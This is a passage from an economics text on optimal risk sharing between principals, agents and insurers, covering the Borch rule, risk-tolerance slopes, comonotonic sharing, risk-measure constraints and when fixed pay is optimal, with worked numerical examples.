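With either approach, adding members can make an equilibrium possible, because a total close to zero becomes less likely. In another of Aase's examples, the total is the sum of independent, exponentially distributed amounts, one for each member. If a = 10, his theorem guarantees an equilibrium for more than 20 members, whereas 10 are enough under Kramkov's condition.

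### Fair exchanges

Buhlmann and Jewell proposed choosing the weights by a standard of fairness instead of market prices. The simplest version is the condition they used to set the boundaries between layers, which compares average claims. More generally, the companies agree in advance on a formula for pricing claims, and each company's claims must have the same price before and after the exchange.

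With n companies there are n − 1 numbers to choose, and fairness gives n − 1 independent conditions, because if all companies but one break even, the last must as well. Buhlmann and Jewell proved that exactly one Pareto-optimal exchange is fair if claims are bounded and at least one company is strictly risk-averse, which counting conditions and unknowns alone does not prove. Raising a company's weight reduces its share of the claims and increases the others' shares, so one can find the solution by adjusting the weights step by step. The theorem needs no limit on relative risk aversion. Unlike market prices, the formula for judging fairness does not change with the weights.

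A fair exchange can leave a company worse off than it was alone. Buhlmann and Jewell calculated an example with two companies that each have average claims of 20, exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 10. Alone, each company regards its claims as equivalent to a sure loss of 34.14, and a fair pool reduces this to 24.57. But if the second company's risk tolerance is only about 4, the first has to bear so much of the largest claims that its equivalent loss returns to 34.14. If the second company is even more cautious, the first would do better alone.

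With three companies, two may prefer to leave the third out. In this example each company's claims average 10, and the table shows the equivalent certain loss:

| Company | Risk tolerance | Alone | B and C pool | All three pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20.53 | 20.53 | 10.38 |
| B | 10 | 13.71 | 10.84 | 11.08 |
| C | 20 | 11.77 | 11.48 | 11.72 |

All three companies do better in a joint pool than alone, and A gains most. But B and C would each do better by 0.24 in a pool without A. If A paid each of them 0.24 to let it join, it would still reduce its equivalent loss from 20.53 to 10.86, although the exchange would no longer be fair by the companies' own standard.

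## How the payment varies with the outcome

When both parties have logarithmic utility, the agent receives the same fraction of every outcome. In the earlier example with a logarithmic principal, a square-root agent and λ = 0.1875, the agent receives 25% of an outcome of 50 but 36% of an outcome of 100. How fast pay rises with the outcome depends on how much each party dislikes risk.

The Borch rule, G′(x − w) = λU′(w), holds at every outcome, so its two sides must change together as x rises. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

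G″(x − w)(1 − w′) = λU″(w)w′.

Now divide the left side by −G′(x − w) and the right side by −λU′(w), which are equal. The result is Aₚ(1 − w′) = Aₐw′, where Aₚ is the principal's absolute risk aversion at x − w and Aₐ is the agent's at w. Solving for the slope gives

w′(x) = Aₚ / (Aₚ + Aₐ).

In the example, Aₚ is 1/64 and Aₐ is 1/72 at an outcome of 100, so the agent receives 53% of a small increase. This agrees with the earlier payments of 35.47 at an outcome of 99 and 36 at 100. At an outcome of 50, the agent receives only 40% of a small increase.

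If both parties are strictly risk-averse, the slope is strictly between 0 and 1, so both gain when the outcome improves. The slope is 0 if only the principal is risk-neutral and 1 if only the agent is. The weight λ does not appear in the formula, but it affects the slope by determining how much money each party has and hence how risk-averse each is.

### Sharing risk in proportion to tolerance

The formula is easier to remember in terms of risk tolerance, T = 1/A:

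w′(x) = Tₐ / (Tₚ + Tₐ).

Wilson proved the same result for syndicates of any size. *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) restates it. Each member's share of a small change in the total equals that member's risk tolerance divided by the sum of all members' risk tolerances, and this sum is the group's risk tolerance.

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, repeats a rule of thumb that a person's risk tolerance is roughly the amount r at which they are indifferent to an even chance of winning r or losing r/2. The rule is exact for logarithmic utility, because risk tolerance then equals the person's money, and an even chance of doubling or halving that money has a certainty equivalent equal to the original amount. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 100, an even chance of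 winning 100 or losing 50 is worth about −0.8, which is close to zero.

Smith studies companies whose shareholders own fixed fractions of the proceeds. A shareholder with risk tolerance T who owns a fraction s of the company wants it to take risks as if the company's risk tolerance were T/s. If each shareholder's fraction is proportional to their risk tolerance, T/s is the same for all of them.

The same reasoning applies to the farm. Suppose the owner and the worker both have exponential utility, with risk tolerances of 100 and 33.3 respectively. Under the optimal contract, the worker takes a quarter of the proceeds, and both want the farm run with a tolerance of 133.3. If they split the proceeds equally instead, the worker wants a tolerance of 66.7 and the owner wants 200. They would then disagree about a new crop that would add 100 or subtract 50 with equal probability, independently of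 the rest of the harvest. The owner would plant it and the worker would object, though the worker would agree to it with a quarter share.

### When the contract is a straight line

With exponential utility, risk aversion is a constant, γₚ for the principal and γₐ for the agent. The slope is therefore γₚ/(γₚ + γₐ) at every outcome. If the coefficients are 1 and 3, or 0.01 and 0.03, the agent receives a quarter of each extra unit. The full contract, whose existence Martin and Réveillac proved, is

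w(x) = [γₚx + ln(λγₐ/γₚ)] / (γₚ + γₐ).

A higher λ raises the agent's pay by the same amount in every outcome and does not change the slope. An agent who can bargain for better terms should therefore ask for a larger fixed payment rather than a larger share.

Straight-line contracts are also optimal for a wider class of utility functions, those whose risk tolerance is linear in money:

| Utility, U(w) | Risk tolerance, T(w) | Slope of T |
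|---|---|---|
| Exponential: −e^(−γw) | 1/γ | 0 |
| Logarithmic: ln w | w | 1 |
| Logarithmic above a minimum: ln(w − 20) | w − 20 | 1 |
| Square-root: √w | 2w | 2 |
| −1/w | w/2 | 1/2 |
| Quadratic: w − w²/(2d) | d − w | −1 |

The contract is a straight line if both parties have linear risk tolerance with the same slope, b. (Wilson called this slope "cautiousness", a confusing name, since a higher value means that risk tolerance grows faster with money.) The agent's tolerance is then Tₐ = cₐ + bw and the principal's is Tₚ = cₚ + b(x − w). Their sum, cₚ + cₐ + bx, depends on the outcome but not on how the parties divide it. If the agent's tolerance is a fraction s of this sum at some outcome, the agent receives s of the next unit. The agent's tolerance then rises by bs and the sum rises by b, so the fraction stays at s and the slope of the contract is s at every outcome.

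A linear contract need not pass through the origin. In the earlier example where the principal needs more than 10 and the agent more than 20, both have a tolerance slope of 1. With λ = 0.75, pay is 20 + (3/7)(x − 30), so the agent gets 3/7 of each extra unit, but the agent's share of the total changes with the outcome. Unlike in the exponential case, a higher λ makes this contract steeper.

Finance textbooks call this result the mutual fund theorem, because each investor can get the optimal share by combining a safe asset with part of a single fund that holds everything. The assumption that everyone has the same slope is demanding. For a person with constant relative risk aversion a, the slope is 1/a. Hara and colleagues cite a study by Barsky and coauthors in which median relative risk aversion was about 7, with 5% of people at 33 or more and another 5% at 1.3 or less. The slopes at those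 two cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.77.

*Efficient risk sharing* (2000) describes efficient sharing as typically nonlinear, except in groups whose members' utility functions are all exponential, all logarithmic or all power functions with the same exponent. Outside these cases, how a group shares a risk may affect which risk it should choose. Differing beliefs give another reason to prefer linear contracts. According to Amershi and Stoeckenius, a group that can act as a syndicate whatever its members believe must use them.

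### When the contract curves

Suppose the principal has logarithmic utility, the agent has U(w) = −1/w, and λ = 1. The Borch rule is 1/(x − w) = 1/w², or

x = w + w².

| Outcome | Agent's pay | Principal keeps | Agent's share of the outcome | Agent's share of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 14% |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 11% |

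The agent is paid w and has a risk tolerance of w/2. The principal keeps w² and has a risk tolerance equal to that amount. Both become more tolerant as the outcome improves, but the principal's tolerance rises much faster, so the principal takes on more of the risk. In very poor outcomes, the agent is the more tolerant of the two and bears more of the risk. When the outcome is 0.11, the agent receives 0.10 and the principal keeps 0.01.

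The curvature follows from differentiating the slope formula:

w″/w′ = (1 − w′)(Tₐ′ − Tₚ′) / (Tₚ + Tₐ).

Pay therefore curves upward where the agent's risk tolerance rises faster with money than the principal's, and downward where it rises more slowly. In this example, Tₐ′ is 1/2 and Tₚ′ is 1, so pay curves downward. With the square-root agent and the logarithmic principal, Tₐ′ is 2 and Tₚ′ is 1, which is why pay rose from 25% to 36% of the outcome. The levels of the two tolerances affect how steep the contract is, but not which way it curves.

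In a larger group, Hara and colleagues compare each member's tolerance slope with the group average, weighted by the members' shares of the next unit. As the total grows, members with steeper slopes take more of each extra unit, so the average rises. A member whose slope is in the middle can therefore start above the average and end below it.

Suppose A, B and C have marginal utilities of y⁻¹, y⁻² and y⁻⁴, with weights of 1, 36 and 4,096. Their tolerance slopes are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and they divide the next unit as follows:

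| Total | A's share of the next unit | B's | C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 3% | 41% | 55% |
| 15 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 56 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 159 | 71% | 24% | 5% |

B's share of the next unit peaks at a total of 15. Hara and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever tolerance is linear and the slopes differ. The rule for the members with the steepest slope always curves upward, the rule for those with the flattest slope always curves downward, and the rule for everyone else curves upward and then downward. A's share of the total approaches 100% as the total grows without bound, and C's share approaches 100% as the total falls to zero.

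An investor like A can build an upward-curving share by holding part of the total and buying options on it. Under this theory, people therefore have a reason to trade options even when they agree about every probability, because their risk tolerances respond differently to wealth.

Curved sharing rules are harder to calculate when risk is shared over time. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) studies two investors who share a risky venture that may end at any moment, and who consume only when it ends. Even with two people and one risky asset, the paper only approximates the optimal contract, though the approximation is good for reasonable parameter values.

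### What a contract reveals about preferences

Even with the slope formula, we can infer little about people's preferences from their contract alone. Hara showed that any set of sharing rules is efficient for some group of risk-averse people with expected utility, provided the rules add up to the total and each rises smoothly from zero without limit as the total does. These people's utility functions can also satisfy the Inada conditions.

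To prove this, let p(x) be any smooth, decreasing function that runs from infinity to zero. Let the agent's marginal utility at the payment w(x) and the principal's marginal utility at x − w(x) both equal p(x). Since both amounts rise with x while p falls, each party's marginal utility falls as money rises, so both are risk-averse. The ratio of their marginal utilities is 1 in every outcome, so the Borch rule holds.

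Because p can be chosen freely, each contract fits many pairs of preferences. For the curved contract above, p(x) = 1/x gives U′(w) = 1/(w + w²) and G′(z) = 1/(z + √z). At an outcome of 6, the agent receives 2, the principal keeps 4, and both marginal utilities are 1/6. This agent's relative risk aversion rises from 1 towards 2 as pay grows, whereas the original agent's is always 2.

A quarter share, w = x/4, is just as ambiguous. It is optimal if both parties have logarithmic utility and λ is 1/3. It is also optimal if they have exponential utility with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.03 and a λ, also 1/3, that makes the fixed payment zero. What the two cases have in common is the ratio of risk aversions, since the slope formula implies

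Aₐ/Aₚ = (1 − w′)/w′.

If the slope is one quarter, the agent must be three times as risk-averse as the principal at the amounts they receive. The reason is that the agent has a third as much money, if utility is logarithmic, or a different temperament, if it is exponential. The contract alone is not enough to tell which reason applies or whether either party dislikes risk strongly.

If one party's utility function were known, the Borch rule would give the other party's marginal utility at every observed payment, up to the factor λ. Market prices can be used instead if they reveal p, the value of an extra unit of money at each total. Hara proved that the sharing rules and the group's utility function together determine each person's utility function, apart from an added constant that has no effect on choices.

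Even if we assume a form for the utility functions, we may not be able to infer each party's risk aversion from the contract. If both parties have constant relative risk aversion, the curved contract implies that the agent's coefficient is twice the principal's, but coefficients of 1 for the principal and 2 for the agent lead to the same payments as 2 and 4.

Hara applied the theorem to a well-known argument by Friend and Blume, whose evidence doesn't support their conclusion that constant relative risk aversion is a reasonable assumption. They found in 1975 that the proportion of wealth households put into risky assets varied little with their wealth. This would be expected if everyone held a fixed fraction of the market, but fixed fractions are also efficient for people whose relative risk aversion rises or falls with wealth.

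If two people have the same utility function, either they always receive equal amounts or one of them always receives more. Under the curved contract, the agent receives more than the principal when the outcome is below 2 and less when it is above 2, so their attitudes to risk must differ. Hara found that a shared utility function places no other restriction on increasing rules for two people. There are further restrictions for three or more.

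Some contracts also cannot be optimal for any pair of risk-averse utility functions. Suppose a worker gets 10 if the harvest sells for less than 100 and 30 if it sells for 100 or more. The owner keeps 89 when the harvest sells for 99, but only 70 when it sells for 100. This bonus cannot be an optimal way for people with the same beliefs to share risk, because the owner gets less when the total rises. It also gives the owner a reason to let a little of the crop spoil when the harvest would sell for 100.

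### Rising shares without expected utility

Shares are *comonotonic* if no two move in opposite directions, so that everyone's amount rises or stays the same as the total rises. The slope formula guarantees this for risk-averse people who maximize expected utility. The same result follows from the *comonotonic improvement theorem* of Landsberger and Meilijson (1994), which does not assume a utility function.

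Suppose the outcome is 100 or 50 with equal probability, and the agent's pay is 20 in the good outcome and 40 in the bad one. The principal keeps 80 or 10. If they change the contract to a flat payment of 30, the agent still receives 30 on average, but the pay no longer varies. The principal still keeps 45 on average, but the two amounts move closer together, to 70 and 20. Anyone who prefers less spread around the same average will accept the change.

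By the theorem, any division of a risky total can be replaced by a comonotonic division that gives each person the same average and no more risk. "No more risk" means that every expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function likes the new amount at least as much as the old one. Economists call people who always accept such changes *strongly risk-averse*, whether or not they maximise expected utility.

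Ghossoub and Zhu (2024), in *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities*, describe how later authors extended the result from two people and discrete outcomes to larger groups and continuous, unbounded risks. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026) added a version for people who share risks over several periods.

The theorem depends on shared beliefs. Suppose both parties have logarithmic utility and λ = 1, but the principal thinks the good outcome has a probability of 80% and the agent thinks 20%. The probabilities no longer cancel from the Borch rule, so w/(x − w) is 1/4 in the good outcome and 4 in the bad one. The optimal payments are then the 20 and 40 that the parties abandoned above, which each party now sees as a favourable bet.

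Without expected utility, shares still rise with the total, but the slope formula may no longer apply. Some parties might instead measure risk by *Expected Shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2007), in *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions*, showed that when two parties use measures of this kind, an optimal contract that rises with the total always exists. For a class of measures that includes Expected Shortfall, they found that the best contract is a sum of options on the total, in which one party bears all of the risk within one range and the other bears all of it in the next. Each party's slope is therefore 0 or 1, whereas expected utility usually gives a slope between the two.

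If one party has exponential utility and the other uses Expected Shortfall, the first bears losses up to a threshold and the second bears the excess. Jouini and colleagues saw this as a sign that Expected Shortfall is a less prudent measure than it appears, since its user bears the extreme losses.

*Value-at-Risk* performs even worse. It is the size of loss that a party will exceed with no more than a given probability. A party who judges risk only by this measure ignores how bad the rarest losses are and will agree to bear unlimited amounts of them, so no optimal contract exists.

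### Which constraints keep shares rising

Regulators and contracts often limit the risk that each party may bear. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, asked when the improvement theorem still holds under such limits. They found it is sufficient that replacing anyone's share with a less risky one of the same average never violates the limits. The comonotonic division from the original theorem is then always permitted.

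Fixed caps and floors on payments meet the condition, as do limits on a share's average, variance or Expected Shortfall. Caps do change the slopes, much as in Buhlmann and Jewell's layers. This also happens among companies that judge a loss by its average plus a multiple of its variance. Once one company reaches its cap, the others divide any further loss in proportion to their risk tolerances.

A limit on Value-at-Risk does not satisfy the condition. In Blier-Wong and Lauzier's example, two companies share a total loss of 2 with probability 0.5%, a loss of 4 with probability 0.25%, and no loss otherwise. Each company's probability of bearing more than 1 must not exceed 0.5%. Company 1 measures risk by its average loss in the worst 1% of cases, and Company 2 by its average loss in the worst 0.75%.

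| Total loss | Probability | Best comonotonic division (Company 1, Company 2) | Best division overall (Company 1, Company 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in one half of cases | 0.25% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2, in the other half | 0.25% | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Combined risk | | 2.25 | 2.08 |

The best division splits the same total loss differently in two cases, and Company 2 pays nothing when the loss is greatest. Company 1 can take on more because the limit restricts how often its loss exceeds 1, but not by how much. Replacing the limit with one on Expected Shortfall at the same level would make a comonotonic division optimal again. This matters in practice because European insurance regulation uses Value-at-Risk, while the Swiss solvency test and the newer international rules for banks' trading risks use Expected Shortfall.

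If the limit on one company's share rises faster than the total loss, another company's share can fall as the total rises. Suppose the total loss is 1, 2 or 3, and a treaty fixes one company's share at 0.25 unless the loss is 3, when it may bear up to 1.75. Under the paper's risk measures, it should then bear the full 1.75. As the total rises from 2 to 3, the other company's loss falls from 1.75 to 1.25, because the first company's share rises by 1.5 while the total rises by only 1.

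The pattern also fails when each company must bear the first part of its own losses, because payments then depend on which company suffered the loss, as they do under Gerber's limits.

### When someone enjoys risk

The improvement theorem does not apply to people who seek risk. They prefer to bet against each other, so that one wins when another loses, like the earlier principal and agent whose utility was the square of the money received. Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2025) studied groups with both risk-averse and risk-seeking members in *Optimal Allocations with Distortion Risk Measures and Mixed Risk Attitudes*. In an optimal division with nonnegative shares, the strictly risk-averse members' shares rise and fall together, while the strict risk-seekers' shares move in opposite directions.

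Their model replaces the probability p of a loss above a given size with a distorted probability h(p), and values money linearly. A cautious person might have h(p) = 2p − p², so that a 50% chance of losing counts as 75%. For this person, betting an amount a on a fair coin is as bad as a sure loss of 0.5a, so the other side would have to pay them at least that much to accept the bet.

If the other side is a mild risk-seeker with h(p) = p^1.5, the bet is worth a sure gain of only 0.29a to them, which is too little to give the two a reason to gamble. A stronger risk-seeker with h(p) = p³ values the bet at 0.75a, so both can gain from it. Doubling the stake doubles the gain, so a larger bet is always better for both and no optimal contract exists.

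Ghossoub and colleagues proved that the combined risk has a finite minimum only if, whatever the odds, the cautious person dislikes a bet more than the risk-seeker enjoys it, as is true of the pair with 2p − p² and p^1.5. It is then optimal for the risk-seeker to take all the risk and for the cautious person to hold a sure amount. When the condition fails, an optimum may still exist if the contract limits the stakes, for example by ruling out any profit from a shared loss.

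## Why a risk-neutral principal pays a fixed amount

A principal does not have to enjoy risk in order to bear all of it. Indifference is enough, as long as the agent dislikes risk. For a risk-neutral principal, the Borch rule reduces to

U′(w(x)) = 1/λ.

The right-hand side does not depend on the outcome x. If U is strictly concave, pay is therefore the same in every outcome, which makes the contract deterministic in the strong sense.

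Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort, a, equals the average time that a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine's owner is risk-neutral and earns one unit of money per unit of running time, and the repairman's utility is 2√w − a². In the first best, pay is λ² and effort is 1/(2λ). With λ = ½, the machine runs for 1 unit of time on average, and the repairman receives ¼ however long it runs. Running times have an exponential distribution, so in about 22% of cases the owner earns less from the machine than the repairman's pay and needs other money to cover the difference.

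### Replacing variable pay with a sure amount

A second proof compares whole contracts instead of marginal utilities. Take any contract that the agent would accept and under which pay varies. Let c be its certainty equivalent, so that U(c) = E[U(w(x))]. Strict concavity then gives *Jensen's inequality*:

E[U(w(x))] < U(E[w(x)]).

So U(c) < U(E[w(x)]), and c is smaller than E[w(x)] because the agent prefers more money to less. If the principal instead pays c in every outcome, the agent is just as well off and the principal saves E[w(x)] − c on average. A risk-neutral principal cares only about the average, so no contract with variable pay can be optimal. The lowest fixed payment the agent will accept gives the agent exactly the reservation utility, Ū.

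In the earlier example where both parties had logarithmic utility, the optimal payments of 42.43 and 21.21 cost 31.82 on average and were worth a sure 30 to the agent. A risk-neutral principal would therefore switch to a fixed 30 and save 1.82. (The saving is roughly half the variance of pay times the agent's absolute risk aversion, which comes to 1.77 here.)

This proof does not use derivatives, so U may have kinks, and it does not use the Inada conditions. The certainty equivalent c lies between the lowest and highest payments in the original contract, so if the contract must keep pay between two fixed bounds, c also satisfies those bounds.

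There must also be a permitted payment that gives the agent Ū. No such payment exists if the agent has U(w) = −1/w and the work is unpleasant enough. The principal must also be able to pay c in every outcome, unlike the owner in the earlier example, who had only a harvest of 50 to cover a wage of 64.

The agent does not have to maximise expected utility, as long as the agent values every gamble at less than its average. In *Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints*, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020) proved a related result for two parties who divide a total that is certain. One party is risk-averse, and the other weights probabilities so that bad results count for more. If they have the same beliefs, a sure payment is optimal. Neither party has to be risk-neutral, because the total is certain, so a sure payment to one party leaves the other with a sure amount too.

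*Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) reverses the roles in the certainty-equivalent argument, so that the agent is risk-neutral and the principal is risk-averse. Suppose c is now the principal's average income under any given contract. If the agent instead keeps the whole outcome x and pays the principal a fixed c, the agent's average income stays the same, and the principal gets the same average income without the risk. The agent's pay is then w(x) = x − c, like that of a tenant who pays a fixed rent.

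### When fixed pay is not the only optimum

If part of the agent's utility function is a straight line, the agent is indifferent to small risks there. Fixed pay is still optimal, but other contracts may be just as good.

In an earlier example, the agent's marginal utility was 1 for pay below 20 and 0.5 above 20. Suppose this agent could earn a sure 15 elsewhere. The principal can pay a fixed 15, an even chance of 10 or 20, or any other payments that average 15 and never exceed 20. All of these cost the same on average and give the agent the same expected utility. If the agent could instead earn a sure 30 elsewhere, any payments that average 30 and never fall below 20 are optimal.

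But if the agent's alternative is exactly 20, only a fixed payment of 20 is optimal. An even chance of 10 or 30 also costs 20 on average, but it gives the agent an expected utility of 17.5 instead of 20, because a gain of 10 adds only half as much utility as a loss of 10 removes. In general, a fixed payment is the only optimum unless it lies strictly inside a straight section of the utility function.

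If both parties are risk-neutral, the straight stretch covers all amounts of money, and the theory no longer determines who bears the risk. The textbook chapter *Observable Actions and Risk Neutrality* compares a risk-neutral manager with a risk-averse one at a firm that can dictate the manager's effort. With a risk-neutral manager, the firm makes its highest possible profit, 1,875, with any wages that average 625, such as a fixed 625 or a quarter of whatever is available before wages. With a risk-averse manager, only the fixed 625 achieves this profit.

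### When the agent likes some gambles

Suppose the farm worker has square-root utility but can spend 60 on a horse, which adds 6 to utility. With pay w, the worker's utility is √w without the horse and 6 + √(w − 60) with it, so buying the horse is worthwhile once pay exceeds 64. At that point marginal utility jumps from 1/16 to 1/4, so the utility function is no longer concave.

If the reservation utility is 8, a fixed wage would have to be 64. An even chance of 25 or 85 gives the worker a utility of 5 or 11, which also averages 8, but costs the owner only 55 on average. No contract that gives the worker this utility costs less, because the straight line through these two points touches the worker's utility function at 25 and 85 and lies above it everywhere else. If good and bad years are equally likely, the owner can pay 85 in a good year and 25 in a bad one. If they are not, the contract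 needs a lottery. Fixed pay is best again if the reservation utility is 5 or less, or 11 or more.

If the utility function is convex everywhere, there may be no optimal contract. Suppose U(w) = w² and the agent could earn a sure 30 elsewhere, which gives a utility of 900. A 1% chance of 300 gives the same expected utility at an average cost of 3, and a 0.01% chance of 3,000 gives it at a cost of 0.3. The principal can always save more by offering a larger prize at a smaller probability, unless something limits the size of the prize.

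In *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by setting a lower limit on everyone's share. An optimal division among risk-seekers then gives the whole total to one person in each outcome, even if the total is certain. For example, risk-seekers who own equal shares of a fixed sum would all rather roll a die for the whole of it.

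Lauzier and colleagues cite many experiments that find such preferences. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to make moderate or likely gains, but tend to seek it when they face losses or have a small chance of a gain. In an experiment by Grimm and coauthors, for example, subjects preferred to share risk when they stood to gain but to gamble when they stood to lose. The case for fixed pay is therefore weaker for a worker who sees every wage on offer as a loss compared with last year's.

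An agent with linear utility can still find a gamble worthwhile if they overweight small chances. If the agent treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%, a 1% chance of receiving 100 is worth 5 to them but costs the principal only 1 on average. Convex utility cannot explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and avoids 50-50 bets for similar amounts, which is one reason Lauzier and colleagues go beyond expected utility.

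### When the agent has other income

If the agent also has an uncertain income y from another source, the rule for a risk-neutral principal is U′(w + y) = 1/λ. Total income, w + y, must then be the same in every outcome, so pay w falls whenever y rises.

Suppose a farm worker with square-root utility has a plot of land that yields 20 or nothing, with equal probability, and requires an expected utility of 8. The farm owner should keep the worker's total income at 64 by paying 44 when the plot yields 20 and 64 when it yields nothing. This costs 54 on average, whereas a fixed wage would have to be 54.39. If the plot and the farm do well in the same years, the worker is paid less when the farm's harvest is good.

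The owner may be unable to verify what the plot yields. If pay can depend only on the harvest, the condition becomes

E[U′(w + y) | x] = 1/λ,

where the average is over the values that y might take, given the harvest x. If the plot's yield is independent of the harvest, the best contract is the fixed wage of 54.39. If a good harvest makes a good yield from the plot more likely, pay should still fall somewhat as the harvest improves.

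In *The dynamics of working hours and wages under implicit contracts*, Guerrazzi and Giribone (2022) attribute the distinction between constant pay and constant income to a 1976 article by Shavell. They apply it to workers who have no savings or other income but whose hours vary. A risk-neutral firm that wants to keep these workers' income steady has to stabilise their total earnings, not their hourly wage. If weekly earnings are fixed at 400, the hourly wage is 10 in a 40-hour week and 8 in a 50-hour week.

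### When effort varies with circumstances

Paying the same for 50 hours as for 40 may be optimal even if it seems unfair, depending on how the extra work affects the value of money to the worker.

Suppose the harvest takes more work in a wet year than in a dry one, the two are equally likely, and the owner can dictate the worker's effort in each. If utility has the separable form U(w) − V(a), the Borch rule still requires U′(w) = 1/λ, so pay is fixed. Let U(w) = √w, let V(a) be 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and let the worker's utility from staying at home be 7. Effort costs the worker 1 unit of utility on average, so pay must provide a utility of 8, which means a wage of 64 in both years. The worker's utility after effort is 6 in the wet year and 8 in the dry one. The owner compensates the worker for the extra work in wet years by paying a higher wage every year.

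If the extra effort instead costs money, the worker's utility is U(w − κ(a)), and the rule keeps pay minus the cost the same in every state. Suppose a wet year forces the worker to spend 20 on hired help, and the worker needs a utility of 8. The owner should pay 84 in a wet year and 64 in a dry one, which leaves the worker with 64 in both.

Effort may also change how much the worker enjoys money. Let utility be h√w, where h is 1 in a dry year and 0.8 in a wet one, because the worker is busier in a wet year and has less time to spend the money. The rule becomes h/(2√w) = 1/λ, so pay is proportional to h². The wage in a wet year is therefore only 64% of the wage in a dry one, even though the worker works harder.

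The same issue arises when the agent is risk-neutral. Harris and Raviv had to assume separable utility to get their mirror-image result when the agent learns the circumstances before choosing how hard to work. Without it, money may be worth more in some circumstances than in others, even to a risk-neutral agent.

The owner can pay a fixed wage and still ask for different effort in different years. At a wage of 64, one more unit of pay adds 1/16 to the worker's utility, so an extra unit of V(a) is worth 16 in money. The owner should ask for more effort in any year when it would add more than 16 to the harvest for each extra unit of V(a). The owner must be able to see and enforce the effort, because a fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to supply it.

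### When the two parties hold different beliefs

Let pₚ be the probability that the principal gives to an outcome and pₐ the probability that the agent gives to it. The principal averages G using pₚ, but the participation constraint uses pₐ, because the agent decides whether to accept. The earlier Lagrangian becomes

L = Σ [pₚG(x − w) + λpₐU(w)] − λŪ.

and the condition for each payment is

pₚG′(x − w) = λpₐU′(w).

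If the beliefs differ and the principal is risk-neutral, this becomes

U′(w) = pₚ/(λpₐ).

Pay is now higher in outcomes that the agent considers more likely than the principal does. With logarithmic utility, for example, w = λpₐ/pₚ. In the following table the agent could earn a sure 30 elsewhere, and the principal thinks that outcomes of 100 and 50 are equally likely:

| Agent's probability for x = 100 | Pay when x = 100 | Pay when x = 50 | Average pay, by the principal's beliefs | Average pay, by the agent's beliefs |
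|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.52 | 35.28 | 29.40 | 30.58 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 35.28 | 23.52 | 29.40 | 30.58 |
| 80% | 39.59 | 9.90 | 24.74 | 33.65 |

A pessimistic agent receives more when the outcome is poor, and an optimistic one receives more when it is good.

The certainty-equivalent proof fails here because the parties calculate different averages. In the 60% row, the agent expects pay to average 30.58 and considers the contract as good as a sure 30. But the principal expects to pay 29.40 on average, and so would expect to lose 0.60 by switching to a fixed 30. Whether the contract actually saves the principal money depends on whose beliefs are correct. If the agent's are, it costs the principal 0.58 more than a fixed 30 would.

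Pay can even depend on events that have nothing to do with the outcome. Boonen and Ghossoub assumed that the total is certain, so that any variation in pay is a bet, and found that the optimal contract may depend on a "sunspot", an economist's term for an irrelevant random event, if the parties disagree about its probability. When both have exponential utility, pay equals a constant minus

ln(pₚ/pₐ) / (γₚ + γₐ),

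within any limits on what each party can lose. Here γₚ and γₐ are the principal's and the agent's absolute risk aversion.

Suppose the principal puts the probability of a sunspot at 50%, the agent puts it at 60%, and γₐ is 0.03. If γₚ is 0.01, the agent's pay is 10.1 higher with the sunspot than without it. If the principal is risk-neutral, the difference rises to 13.5. So although a risk-neutral principal is the best insurer when beliefs agree, it also bets more when they differ.

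The limits on losses matter if one party thinks an event is impossible. A principal who is sure there will be no frost would willingly promise unlimited pay if there is frost, because they expect the promise to cost nothing.

A small disagreement need not change the contract if the agent's utility has a kink. Suppose the agent whose marginal utility falls from 1 to 0.5 at a payment of 20 has an alternative of 20. In the 60% case, pₚ/pₐ is 0.83 in the good outcome and 1.25 in the bad one. These differ by a factor of 1.5, less than the factor of 2 between the slopes on either side of the kink, so a fixed payment of 20 is still optimal. In the 80% case the ratios differ by a factor of 4, and the two parties bet.

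### When the principal is only nearly risk-neutral

No real principal is perfectly indifferent to risk. Suppose both parties have exponential utility, the agent's absolute risk aversion is 0.03, the agent could earn a sure 30 elsewhere, and the outcome is 100 or 50 with equal probability. The last column shows how much a fixed payment of 30 would reduce the principal's certainty equivalent, compared with the optimal contract:

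| Principal's absolute risk aversion | Pay when x = 100 | Pay when x = 50 | Loss from paying a fixed 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.83 | 24.33 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 30.82 | 29.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 30.08 | 29.92 | 0.0001 |

As the principal's risk aversion tends to zero, optimal pay approaches a fixed 30. When the principal is close to risk-neutral, reducing risk aversion to a tenth reduces the variation in optimal pay to about a tenth, and the loss from paying a fixed wage instead to about a hundredth. An owner with logarithmic utility and wealth of about 10,000 has an absolute risk aversion of about 0.0001, so a fixed wage is nearly as good for that owner as the exact optimum and much easier to write down.

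How closely pay approximates a fixed amount depends on the size of the stakes. When the principal's risk aversion is 0.0001, the agent receives 0.33% of each extra unit. Pay therefore varies by only 0.17 between outcomes of 50 and 100, but would vary by more than 300 between outcomes 100,000 apart.

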